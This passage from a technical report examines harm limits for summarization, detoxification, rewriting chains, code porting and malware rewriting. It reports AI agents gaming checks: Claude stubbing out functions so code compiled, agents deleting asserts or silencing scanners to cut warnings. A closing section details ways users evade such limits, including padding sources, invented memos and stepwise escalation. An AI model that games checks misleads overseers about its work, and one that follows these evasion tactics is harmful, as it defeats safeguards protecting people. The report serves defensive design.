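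An experienced emergency doctor then rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Omissions averaged 0.67 and inventions 0.42, so most errors were minor. The worst error was an invention in which the summary mentioned a stroke as the likely cause of a patient's vertigo, when the actual diagnosis was migraine. Two omissions could have caused permanent harm. In one, the summary didn't mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke procedure. The study may overstate how often GPT-4 invents information in ordinary use, because in 15 cases the model had filled in words that the hospital had removed to protect patients' privacy.

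Doctors using a summary tool also complained mostly about omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries of patients' records. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. The tool used an early version of GPT-4 that could read only a few notes at once, but physicians often found the missing fact in a note that the tool had summarized. These figures count complaints, so they may not include omissions that a doctor who didn't know the patient failed to notice.

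Newer models still leave things out. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, tested summaries of 25 hospital stays by Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a detector that starts from the source:

1. A small model learns from thousands of past hospital stays which sentences in the notes doctors reflected in their own summaries.
2. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a doctor would be to include its content.
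3. A language model checks whether the new summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences.
4. The detector lists the sentences that the summary doesn't cover.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions for each stay. On average, 5.6 of the ten were clinically meaningful according to at least one clinician. When a language model ranked the sentences instead, the average was 3.3. The true number of meaningful omissions per summary could be higher, since the clinicians reviewed only ten.

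The detector learns what matters from what doctors wrote, so it may also learn to repeat their omissions. In the study by Kahl and colleagues, one summary left out a severe premenstrual disorder even though the patient had changed medication because of it, and the physician wondered whether the model was biased against reporting women's symptoms. If doctors often left out this disorder too, the detector would learn to treat it as unimportant.

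*CARE* (2026), a paper on another method for detecting such errors, cites published omission rates from 3–4% to 47% and invention rates from 1–2% to 42%. Some of this variation may come from whether researchers count errors per fact or per summary. If each important fact has a 3.5% chance of being omitted, a summary that should contain 18 such facts has about a 47% chance of omitting at least one.

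Error rates also don't show how much harm the errors do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summarization, describes a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), which bears more directly on missing warnings, analyzed feedback from users of software that writes up medical visits. One theme was that notes often left out or poorly summarized the risks of surgery and the alternatives. But GPT-4o produced the themes by summarizing the feedback, so the list may be incomplete.

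Sometimes a good summary needs a warning that the source lacks. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists who compared summaries of medical research valued added clarifications, such as a remark that it was too early for definite conclusions. They also didn't want summaries to repeat a source's mistakes or give doses that researchers had tested but regulators had not approved. An input-relative limit allows added warnings because they do no further harm, but a strict faithfulness requirement would forbid them. Developers should therefore let the model add warnings as long as it marks them as its own.

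### From accusation to statement

The minutes of a gardening club record that Mr. Ortiz accused the treasurer, Ms. Bell, of taking $400 from the cash box. Ms. Bell denied it, and an audit found nothing missing. The matter took five minutes of a two-hour meeting about compost. A model might summarize the minutes in any of these ways:

- "The treasurer, Ms. Bell, took $400 from the cash box."
- "Mr. Ortiz accused Ms. Bell of taking $400 from the cash box."
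- "The club discussed a theft allegation against Ms. Bell. An audit found nothing missing."

The opening version is false and possibly libelous. A per-element limit catches it only if the checker treats "Mr. Ortiz said that Ms. Bell took the money" and "Ms. Bell took the money" as different statements. A checker that looks for the same people and events in both texts would pass it.

The version that names Mr. Ortiz is true, but it leaves out the denial and the audit. To catch these omissions, the checker has to start from the source and confirm that the summary includes each reply to an accusation.

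The version with the audit is also true, and fairer, but readers would think the whole meeting was about theft. A developer could compare each topic's share of the meeting with its share of the summary. Theft takes up about 4% of the meeting and 100% of the summary. But a theft allegation probably deserves more space than compost, and no formula can determine how much more.

Real summaries contain similar changes. In the emergency department study by Williams and colleagues, one summary reported a painkiller that doctors had ordered but the patient never received. Others presented an interim plan as the final one. Like the false statement about Ms. Bell, these errors presented something that people had only said or planned as something that had happened. The study didn't count lost attribution separately, so its rate is unclear.

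A change of emphasis can also make a problem look smaller. One physician in the study by Kahl and colleagues noticed that a summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the cardiology note described it as severe. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a patient whose systolic blood pressure reached 177, well above the study's threshold of 140. The model's summary described the patient's blood pressure as normal. This summary could still score well on similarity measures because it was fluent and on topic. A harm classifier would probably not flag it either, because a reassuring sentence doesn't look dangerous.

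### Paraphrase and detoxification

A paraphrase should keep all the content, so there is less reason to drop warnings or replies than in a summary. It is harder to decide how much of the harm to keep. Someone who pastes in an angry email and asks for new wording may want to keep the anger or avoid a fight. If they ask the model to remove the insults, softening the email is part of the task.

Researchers call this detoxification. It means rewriting a text to remove toxic language while keeping the rest of its meaning. An input-relative limit gives little help here, because even an unchanged copy passes. The task needs a required reduction r:

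h(y) ≤ h(x) − r

It also needs a faithfulness requirement for the harmless part of the meaning. The two requirements conflict when the same words carry both the harm and the message. For example, "You're a liar" is an insult, but removing the accusation would remove the whole message.

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) compared two ways of handling this conflict. In span-guided rewriting, the model received a list of the harmful words and changed only those, while in unguided rewriting it could rephrase the whole sentence. Qwen2.5, a small open model, rewrote 60 English sentences both ways, and 31 people compared every pair without knowing which method had produced which version, giving 1,860 judgments.

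More people chose the unguided version for 39 sentences and the span-guided version for 15, with no clear winner for the other six. These examples show why neither method always won:

| Original | Span-guided | Unguided | Votes (span-guided to unguided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a waste of space", with an obscenity | The same sentence without the obscenity | "You don't seem to be contributing much right now." | 4 to 25 |
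| "You're a liar and a fraud. Everyone knows you're fake." | "You're not being entirely honest", plus a remark that some may doubt the person's authenticity | A suggestion that there may be a misunderstanding to clear up | 23 to 8 |
| "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak." | "That was a thoughtful comment—think before you speak." | "Next time, consider your words more carefully." | 4 to 26 |

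In the "waste of space" example, span-guided rewriting left the insult in place, which Park calls residual harm. In the "liar" example, unguided rewriting replaced an accusation with an offer to talk, which is over-modification. The reasons people gave for their choices fit these examples. The most common reason for choosing a span-guided version (42%) was that the other version had changed too much, and the most common reason for choosing an unguided version (36%) was that the other still contained too much harm.

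The results also varied with how harmful Park had labeled the sentences. Among the 30 labeled strongly harmful, the methods were nearly even, with 14 wins for span-guided rewriting and 13 for unguided. Among the 30 labeled mild, unguided rewriting won 26 to 1. Park warns that the labels are rough and that developers shouldn't use them to choose a method. The prompts also differed in more than one way, since the span-guided prompt listed the harmful words and told the model to leave the rest alone.

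All six rewrites in the table would probably pass an input-relative limit, including the one that turned criticism into praise. A single score that combines harm and meaning doesn't solve the problem either. Park calculated a weighted average of the drop in toxicity and the similarity to the original for 30 of the pairs. Span-guided rewriting won 87% of those pairs when only similarity counted and 23% when only toxicity counted, so the winner depended largely on the weights. Park recommends reporting residual harm and over-modification separately.

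Language models were unreliable judges of individual rewrites. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferred unguided rewriting overall, as people did. But on sentences where both the model and the human majority had a clear preference, they agreed about as often as chance would predict, with kappa scores of 0.07 and −0.12. A model might therefore pick the better method on average but still be a poor judge of whether to deliver a particular rewrite.

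### Rewriting a text many times

Text may pass through several models before anyone reads it, for instance when one model summarizes an article and another rewrites the summary for a newsletter. Small changes at each step could add up to a large one.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured how toxicity changed, along with positivity, reading difficulty and length, when models transformed a text repeatedly. They gave 20 human-written texts to six models and fed each output back in as the next input, 50 times. Depending on the chain, the models were told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

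Toxicity quickly fell to near 0 and stayed there. To describe this, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = I + s × initial score

When s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the score toward a fixed value, I ÷ (1 − s), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − |s|, and at a strength of 1 the starting text makes no difference. For example, if I is 0.01 and s is 0.1, a text that starts at 0.80 scores 0.09 after one chain of 50 rewrites and about 0.02 after a second, approaching 0.011.

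Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. Attractors were weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing the text, so the models drifted less when the task gave them less freedom. In two of the models, training to follow instructions seemed to strengthen the toxicity attractor but barely shift its position. The versions without this training already drifted toward harmless text.

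An input-relative limit allows such softening, and even a two-sided limit can miss it if the developer compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose each rewrite lowers the threat score by 0.05 and the limit allows changes of up to 0.1. After 12 rewrites, a threat that scored 0.9 scores 0.3, even though every step passed. Comparing each version with the original text catches both this and slow increases, including those that a user creates deliberately by chaining requests.

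A text can score low on toxicity and still have lost facts from the original. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. Another model checked how many of the original facts remained. Factual accuracy fell gradually in every language. For news articles, it fell about five times as fast on average through Thai as through French.

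Chains with several languages lost facts even faster. When two models took turns translating through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the accuracy score fell to 0.05 out of 1 within ten rounds. Rephrasing in English also lost facts steadily, and the loss hadn't clearly leveled off after 100 rounds.

One example shows how the party at fault can become a victim over repeated rounds. The original article reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen off and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the fine had gone to a bus. After 50, the bus was receiving compensation because a rock had hit it, and the model had invented an explosion. After 100, a small car was receiving the compensation.

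Mohamed and colleagues didn't measure toxicity or added harm, so their results can't show whether such texts become more harmful overall. They did find that stricter instructions not to add, omit or change details reduced the loss, as did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. With the temperature close to 0, accuracy in translation through French dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable.

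Both experiments used models that are now old, and most of them were small. Newer models may lose facts more slowly, but a developer can't judge that from a single rewrite. In the chains that took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B looked less toxic than the smaller Llama 3 model after one step but was much more toxic after nine.

### Which limits catch which failures

The table compares the two main forms of the input-relative limit with the additional check that each failure needs.

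| Failure | Limit on the whole text's harm score | Per-element limit | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathered facts | Can miss it, because the source contains the same facts | Misses it | Use the most harmful single passage as the baseline |
| Dropped warning | Misses it, unless the score reflects the danger of following the text | Misses it | Look for every warning from the source in the output |
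| Accusation turned into a statement | Usually misses it | Catches it if the speaker counts as part of the statement | Compare who said what in both texts |
| Dropped denial | Usually misses it | Misses it | Look for every reply to an accusation in the output |
| Residual harm | Misses it | Misses it | Require a minimum reduction in harm |
| Over-modification | Misses it | Misses it | Set a separate minimum for faithfulness |
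| Drift over many rewrites | Misses falls, and can miss small rises at each step | Misses lost facts, and misses added harm once it is in the previous version | Compare each version with the original text |

An absolute limit does better in two of these cases. A fixed limit on detailed profiles of private people would catch the sentence about the Hallorans however the model assembled it, and a low enough threshold would catch an insult that remains after detoxification. An absolute limit would still miss the summary about the beans, and usually the one about Ms. Bell, because both look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the source.

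Checking the output for every warning and denial can be quick and inexpensive, even for a long source. The method of Lin and colleagues took less than 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary. The cost was low because the small model had already learned what mattered from 5,000 hospital stays. For recipes or club minutes, a developer would first have to find out which sentences readers need.

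## Refactoring and porting code

Refactoring changes a program's structure but keeps its behavior, for example by splitting one long function into five short ones. Porting also keeps the behavior but moves the program to another programming language. Both are easier to check than a rewrite of prose, because a developer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

Code can be harmful because it has a flaw that endangers its users, such as a login page that accepts an empty password, or because someone wrote it to attack people, for instance by stealing their saved passwords. A careless rewrite can make the login page more dangerous, but a rewrite of the password stealer is dangerous if it works correctly.

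### No vulnerability that the source lacked

For flaws, an input-relative limit can require that the output contain no vulnerability that the source lacked. If V(x) is the set of vulnerabilities in the source and V(y) the set in the output, the limit is

V(y) ⊆ V(x)

This is a per-element limit with vulnerabilities as the elements. A checker has to match flaws by what an attacker could do with them, since their position in the code often changes.

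An absolute limit would require V(y) to be empty, which would rule out faithful work on a lot of existing software. In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2025) ran a verification tool on 2,653 C programs, mostly short solutions to programming contest problems, and found potential flaws in about 70% of them.

The input-relative limit has the opposite weakness, because it allows new code to keep every flaw in the old code. If a program has 40 security holes, the limit allows a port that keeps all of them but rejects a port that closes 39 and opens one new hole, although most users would be much safer with the second port.

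### A refactoring that passes every test

Suppose a bank's software contains this Python function, which returns the balance after a withdrawal:

```
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if not 0 < amount <= balance:
        raise ValueError("invalid amount")
    return balance - amount
```

A model refactors it to give the result a name:

```
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    remaining = balance - amount
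    if remaining < 0:
        raise ValueError("invalid amount")
    return remaining
```

The bank has three tests. Withdrawing 30 from 100 must leave 70, withdrawing 100 must leave 0, and withdrawing 150 must cause an error. Both versions pass all three, and the tests run every line of each.

But the new version no longer checks that the amount is positive. If a customer asks to withdraw −500 from a balance of 100, the original rejects the request. The new version subtracts −500 and returns a balance of 600.

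A fourth test with a negative amount would have caught the mistake, but someone would have had to think to write it. The bank could instead run both versions on thousands of random amounts and look for differences, which would expose the missing check even if nobody suspected it.

### Editing the same code repeatedly

Models also remove checks in practice. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which scanners and experts had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o edited each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, and nobody corrected the code between rounds. Because the originals had no known vulnerabilities, any found in the 400 resulting versions counts as one that GPT-4o added.

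| Instruction | Vulnerabilities | Critical vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Make the code more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |
| Make the code better | 67 | 14 |

The programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first round and 6.2 in the last three rounds. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds.

Adding features isn't a transformation task, because it calls for new content. The efficiency instruction is closer to refactoring, since the model had to keep the same functionality, yet it led to the most critical vulnerabilities. In the first round, GPT-4o removed the bounds checks from a program that managed memory. These checks stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it should use. By the tenth round, the program could overwrite other data.

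In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five models reviewed their own code for security problems over three rounds, and the code from all five became safer. The starting code probably explains much of the difference from Shukla and colleagues' results. About a quarter to a third of the code in the Reflexion experiment was vulnerable at first, so the edits could remove flaws as well as add them. Shukla and colleagues started with programs that had no known flaws. In their experiment, edits made under the security instruction also added far fewer vulnerabilities than edits made under the other three instructions.

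As with repeated rewriting of prose, a checker should compare each version of the code with the original as well as with the previous version. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), a study of models that repeatedly repair server setup code, also measures security after every round, which can show when security starts to decline.

### Flaws that ports add and flaws they keep

Many developers want to port old C programs to Rust for security reasons. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) cites industry estimates that about 70% of reported vulnerabilities come from mistakes in handling memory. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could make such mistakes, but programmers can bypass these protections by marking a block of code as "unsafe".

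In *When Code Crosses Borders*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both added and inherited flaws. They collected 480 files with a patched security hole and 240 that were still vulnerable. Five models from 2024 and early 2025 produced 6,000 translations of these files, which security researchers compared with the sources.

| Translation | Patched files that became vulnerable | Vulnerable files that kept their flaw |
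|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 42.6% | 69.3% |
| Java to Go | 38.5% | 65.7% |
| PHP to Python | 41.5% | 75.7% |
| PHP to Go | 37.6% | 72.7% |
| C or C++ to Rust | 18.2% | 54.5% |
| All | 36.9% | 65.4% |

The first column of percentages shows violations of the input-relative limit. The flaws in the second column don't violate it, so the limit would allow about 1,180 translations with a known vulnerability, except any that also contain a new one.

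In about a third of the added flaws, the translation lost or weakened a check on the user's input, as in the bank example. In another third, the model chose the wrong security function or left one out. For example, some translations from Java replaced a safe database query with one that mixes the user's text into the command, which lets an attacker change what the command does.

Rust did best in both columns, but its protections don't cover every kind of flaw. Farrukh and colleagues had six models translate their C programs into Rust, and three Rust checking tools reported no vulnerabilities in the results. When the researchers examined some of the programs by hand, they found that arithmetic overflows had often remained. An overflow occurs when a number is too large for its storage, and the program may continue with a wrong value.

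By default, Rust stops the program at an overflow in test builds but not in the release builds that users receive, so a port can look safer in testing than it is in use. Programmers can call functions that check each calculation, but only 0.15% of the correct translations used them.

Everyday refactoring seems to add flaws less often. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) studied 438 sets of changes that AI agents proposed to real projects. They ran Bandit, a program that scans Python code for risky patterns, before and after each change. Of 2,528 files, 4.7% ended up with more security warnings, 3.5% with fewer and 91.8% with the same number. Most of the new warnings concerned risky habits rather than severe vulnerabilities.

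The 4.7% isn't directly comparable with the 36.9% for ports, because Chang and colleagues chose files whose security depended on a particular patch, and most ordinary files don't depend on one in this way. The 4.7% may also be too low, because a file that lost one warning and gained a different one counted as unchanged.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

These studies mostly used short programs or single files. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger port. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript, and its 535,496 lines were ported from a language called Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and develops Claude. The port cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

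The main check on equivalence was Bun's existing test suite. The suite was written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, it made nearly 1.4 million checks in over 60,000 tests. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on all platforms, and confirmed that the tests were actually running.

At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

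At one point, when the goal was to make all the code compile, Claude replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. An empty function has no vulnerabilities, so it would pass the input-relative limit, just as an empty translation does. The limit doesn't require the output to be faithful to the original code, but the tests added that requirement.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that stopped working), all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line in Zig checked a condition and also updated a list. Its Rust counterpart runs only in test builds, so the update never happened in release builds.

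In another regression, the port made an inherited flaw easier to trigger but its effect less dangerous. The Zig code could write just past the end of a list, but only after storing several million file names. The port accidentally lowered that number to about 270,000, which real projects reached. Rust then stopped the program, whereas Zig's release builds for macOS and Linux would have written into the wrong memory. A limit that only checks whether the original code had the flaw would miss both changes.

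The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release. A rule against any new fault would have blocked the port, even though Sumner reports that the port made Bun more stable overall. The team kept checking the code after the merge, with 11 rounds of security review and automated tests that ran Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times on generated inputs.

### Whether to fix, flag or preserve an old flaw

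A model that finds an existing vulnerability while refactoring can fix it, report it or copy it without comment. Copying it silently satisfies the limit but is usually the worst choice, because the user may never learn about the problem.

Fixing the flaw seems better, and the objection to correcting a bomb recipe doesn't apply, because this correction makes people safer. But a fix changes the program's behavior. Other software may depend on the old behavior, and a reviewer who expects only structural changes may not notice if the fix is faulty. If the user later reverts the refactoring, they also lose the fix.

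A good default is to preserve the code's behavior, tell the user about the flaw and offer the fix as a separate change. The user can then test and install the fix without waiting for the rest of the work. The warning should go to the user privately, because a comment in public code would also inform attackers. If the user has asked for security improvements, the model can fix the flaw directly and describe the change.

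A port sometimes can't preserve a flaw. Safe Rust doesn't allow many of the memory errors that C permits, so copying them would mean bypassing the language's protections. Hardly anyone would want that, so the model should just explain what has changed.

Models already remove some flaws without being asked. In the study by Chang and colleagues, translation removed the flaw from about 35% of the vulnerable files, although the basic instructions gave no guidance on security. Some of these fixes may have been accidental, since only 63% of all translations worked like the original.

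Some users need refactored code to keep its flaws. Researchers who train programs to detect vulnerabilities need many varied examples, and *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) used a model to produce them by refactoring vulnerable functions. The instructions prohibited fixing the flaws or changing which inputs triggered them. A silent fix would be as damaging here as softening is in translation, because the fixed code would still be labeled "vulnerable".

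### Tests, scanners and proofs

No single check enforces the limit for all flaws. The table compares the main options.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Both versions behave alike on the tested inputs | Attacks that nobody wrote a test for |
| Random inputs to both versions | Both versions behave alike on many more inputs | Rare inputs, and flaws that both versions share |
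| Static analysis of both versions | Which known risky patterns are new | Missing checks and unfamiliar patterns |
| Proof of equivalence | Both versions behave alike on every input the proof covers | Flaws that both versions share |
| Proof of a security property | The output has that property on every input the proof covers | Any property that nobody stated |

A direct way to apply the limit is to run static analysis, which scans code without running it, on both versions and compare the warnings. The comparison depends on the scanner's accuracy. Chang and colleagues tested scanners on 60 translated Python samples. CodeQL found 29% of the vulnerable samples. Bandit found 67%, but half of its flags were wrong. A system of several language models that compared each translation with its source found 76%, and 83% of its flags were correct.

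A warning can also disappear without the code becoming safer. Almukhtar and colleagues found that agents sometimes moved the flagged code to another file, deleted it or made the scanner ignore it. Comparing whole projects instead of single files would prevent moved code from being counted as fixed.

The most misleading warnings concerned Python's "assert" statement, which stops the program if a condition is false. Bandit warns about asserts because Python can skip them in some settings. In a sample of changes that removed many warnings, the researchers counted 16 cases where agents deleted asserts and only 4 where they replaced them with permanent checks. If a deleted assert was the only check on some input, the code became less safe even though it produced fewer warnings. Adding an assert creates a new warning, which was the most common security warning the agents introduced.

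Human review has limits too. Chang and colleagues asked 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in eight samples of translated code, and the developers were right 49.6% of the time on average. Senior developers were right 67.2% of the time but took more than twice as long as junior ones.

A formal proof can cover inputs that no one has tested. For the bank function, the developer could specify that it must either report an error or return a balance between zero and the old balance, and a proof would have to show this for every possible amount. The original function has this property, but nobody could prove it for the refactored version, because −500 is a counterexample.

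Models can write such proofs despite making mistakes, because a small, reliable program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are therefore one of the best uses for language models, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. For example, a developer might ask for a proof that no input up to a set size can make an image-reading library crash with a memory error.

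A proof like this sets an absolute limit because it applies to the output whatever the source contained. To make the limit input-relative, a developer could prove which security properties the source has and require the output to have them too. A proof of equivalence is stricter, since it rules out both new flaws and repairs in the behavior it covers. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes machine-checked translation from Rocq to Lean, two languages for writing proofs. A person defines correct translation once, and a machine checks every translation against that definition.

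Proofs still depend on someone choosing the right property to prove. A proof that a program never misuses memory wouldn't reveal the missing check in the bank function, because paying a customer 500 for a negative withdrawal involves no memory error.

### Programs written to attack

Rewriting malicious software can add harm even if its behavior stays the same. Security programs recognize known malware partly by its code, so a version that does the same thing with different code may go undetected for longer.

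Suppose a password stealer reaches 10,000 computers and security software stops it on 95% of them, leaving 500 victims. A rewritten version behaves identically, but the software stops it on only 60%, leaving 4,000 victims. Because the rewrite adds no malicious function, it could get the same harm score as the original, yet it does eight times as much damage. In the earlier formula for expected harm, severity stays the same but more attacks succeed.

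Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware discovered in June 2025 that was designed to avoid antivirus software by having Google's Gemini model rewrite the malware's code. The rewriting feature was inactive in the samples, and the malware showed no ability to break into a victim's computer or network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it and used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini's refusals.

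By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had identified several groups using AI to help disguise malware, including malware aimed at Ukrainian organizations. It said this work was often experimental and didn't measure how much longer the disguised programs escaped detection.

The existing-access argument is weak here. The attacker already has the program but asks for a rewrite because the existing version no longer works well enough. Developers could count any drop in how easily the program is recognized as added harm, but measuring it would require testing the output against many security products, which change constantly. A hard ceiling is simpler. Under it, the model refuses to produce new working versions of programs it recognizes as malicious.

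That ceiling shouldn't stop security analysts from studying malware. To understand a deliberately obscured program, an analyst needs a readable explanation and usually doesn't need another working copy. A model can explain each part and rewrite fragments in plain code without assembling them into a working program. When analysts need a complete working version, the model's developer could provide it only to verified security teams.

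## How the limit can be gamed, and what counters it

An input-relative limit compares the output with a source that the user chooses. Someone who wants a harmful output may therefore be able to loosen the limit by changing what they paste in, which they couldn't do with an absolute limit. They can also present a request for new content as a transformation, or split the work so that no single check covers all of it.

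### Sources written for the occasion

The existing-access argument relies on the source existing before the request. Suppose someone invents a "leaked memo" in which a named surgeon admits to operating drunk, and asks a model to summarize it as a news item. The summary passes the limit because it adds nothing to the memo, but it makes the lie look like reporting.

A faithfulness requirement helps a little if it covers attribution, because "An unsigned memo alleges that the surgeon operated drunk" does less damage than the bare accusation. A ban on summarizing serious accusations would prevent more harm, but it would also keep a journalist from getting a real memo summarized.

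Inventing a source works less well for someone who wants information. A person who doesn't know how to do something dangerous can't write out the instructions, so their source has gaps, such as headings with nothing under them. If the model fills the gaps, it is generating the text, whatever the user calls the task. The permission should therefore cover only statements in the source, so a bare heading justifies only a translated heading. OpenAI's 2025 bans on inferring missing parts and on retrieving texts from a title or link work this way.

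Assembled sources are harder to deal with. A user might collect fragments from many places, including the model's own earlier answers, and ask for one orderly document. Every statement is in the source, so the output passes a per-element limit even if the whole is far more useful than any fragment. The developer can instead compare the whole document with the most harmful single fragment, the baseline suggested for the village newsletter. This will sometimes block people who are just merging their notes.

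### Why the model can't check where a text came from

A model receives the same text whether the user found a pasted manual in a library, wrote it or got it from another chatbot. If the user explains where it came from, that explanation is also unverified text from the user.

The conversation may not be genuine either. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec notes that developers can send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Developers can also supply any data they want under the "user" label. A model that receives requests through a developer's application can't tell whether there is a separate end user.

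The company running the model could compare each pasted text with what the model recently wrote for the same account, which would catch users who resubmit the model's answers as source text. But the company would have to store private conversations, and the check would fail if the user reworded the text or got it from another company's model.

Rules are safer when they give the right result even if the user lies about the source. OpenAI applied this reasoning to requests for political persuasion. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer general arguments but not tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be its target.

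The transformation exception partly meets this standard, since users have to supply the text rather than just claim to have it. But the rule applies equally to invented and real texts, and its justification, that the user already had access to the material, may not hold for a text the user pieced together an hour ago.

### Padding the source

A user can raise the baseline by adding extreme material. Suppose a mildly insulting letter to a neighbor scores 0.20, and the margin is 0.05. The user appends a page of death threats from a crime novel, which raises the source's score to 0.90. The output is now allowed to score up to 0.95, so the model could turn the insult into a threat and still pass.

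This works because the limit applies the whole source's score to every part. Limits per category help only when the padding and the added harm are in different categories, and here both are threats. A per-element limit works better because it compares the letter in the output with the letter in the source and ignores the novel.

The newsletter baseline is especially easy to inflate, since one extreme paragraph raises it for the entire output. A developer can fix this by counting only the passages that the output draws on. Pasting a murder story into the village newsletter would then not change what the model may write about the Hallorans.

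Extreme padding can also backfire, because some models refuse more often when harmful material is varied. In translation tests by Chu and colleagues, replacing five copies of one hateful passage with five different passages lowered GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful responses by 30 percentage points. The same change made no significant difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo or Vicuna, and all three models are old.

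Harmless padding is meant to hide a harmful passage. Chu and colleagues found that filters are less likely to detect such a passage when the harmless text around it is longer, so a long text's score can't be assumed to reflect its worst part. The remedy is to score the text in short segments and act on the highest score.

They tested this remedy with segments of up to 300 words. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 produced a harmful translation of padded hateful passages when each filter screened the input.

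| Filter | Whole text screened at once | Text screened in segments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Filtering by segment helped in every case, but the choice of filter mattered at least as much. OpenAI's classifier did better on whole texts than the first two versions of Llama Guard did on segments. Its low figures also suggest that padding weakened it much less than it weakened the other filters.

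Screening in segments causes more false alarms on long documents. A 12,000-word report contains 40 segments of 300 words. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18%

A developer could use a second classifier to confirm each flag before blocking anything. Segments also don't help when the harm comes from combining many individually harmless passages.

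### Requests to polish, complete or extend

Polishing, like correcting, can add almost nothing or a great deal. Suppose a user asks the model to polish a plan they've written for a fake charity. The model might fix only the spelling, or it might rewrite a weak paragraph about reassuring donors so that it fools more of them. That second edit would have broken OpenAI's 2025 rule on illicit behavior, which prohibited improving plans that users supply.

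One solution is to divide the output into the part carried over from the source and the part that is new, and to apply a different limit to each:

h(carried-over part) ≤ min(c, h(x) + e)

h(new part) ≤ t

The new part must then meet the same absolute limit as a request with no source. A novelist can still ask for the next chapter, and a tenant can still ask for a half-written complaint to be finished. But a violent first chapter doesn't justify putting working bomb instructions in the second.

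The checker has to find the new part to apply this rule, and groundedness scores are too coarse for that. A check based on them would pass nearly all the harmful polished passages in the experiment by Chu and colleagues. Even the lowest average among the nine models, GPT-5.2's, was 4.67 out of 5. GPT-5.2 may have added more than the others, but its score doesn't show what it added or whether that was harmful.

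A checker that matches each statement in the output to a source in the input can find a new step or figure. It will probably miss the improved paragraph in the charity plan, which may make the same statements in more convincing words. For persuasive texts, a developer would also need to compare how persuasive the two versions are, but an honest fundraiser who asks for polishing also wants the text to be more persuasive.

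### Ten small steps

Suppose a manager's reminder to an employee scores 0.10 for threats. The manager asks for a slightly firmer version, then a firmer version of that one, and so on. The margin is 0.05, and each output becomes the source for the next step. After n steps, the limit is

h(y_n) ≤ h(x) + n × e

Ten steps allow a total rise of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the score can go from 0.10 to 0.60 even though every step stayed within the limit. A hard ceiling of 0.95 wouldn't block anything until the 18th step.

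The mistake is to treat each new source as independent of the model. If the developer compares every version with the original, the limit stays at

h(y_n) ≤ h(x) + e

and the message may never score above 0.15, however many steps the manager takes. Ordinary scoring errors don't justify a larger margin for later versions, because the classifier scores each version afresh and its errors don't add up. In the experiments on repeated rewriting, toxicity usually fell, so a steady rise may well mean that someone is steering the model.

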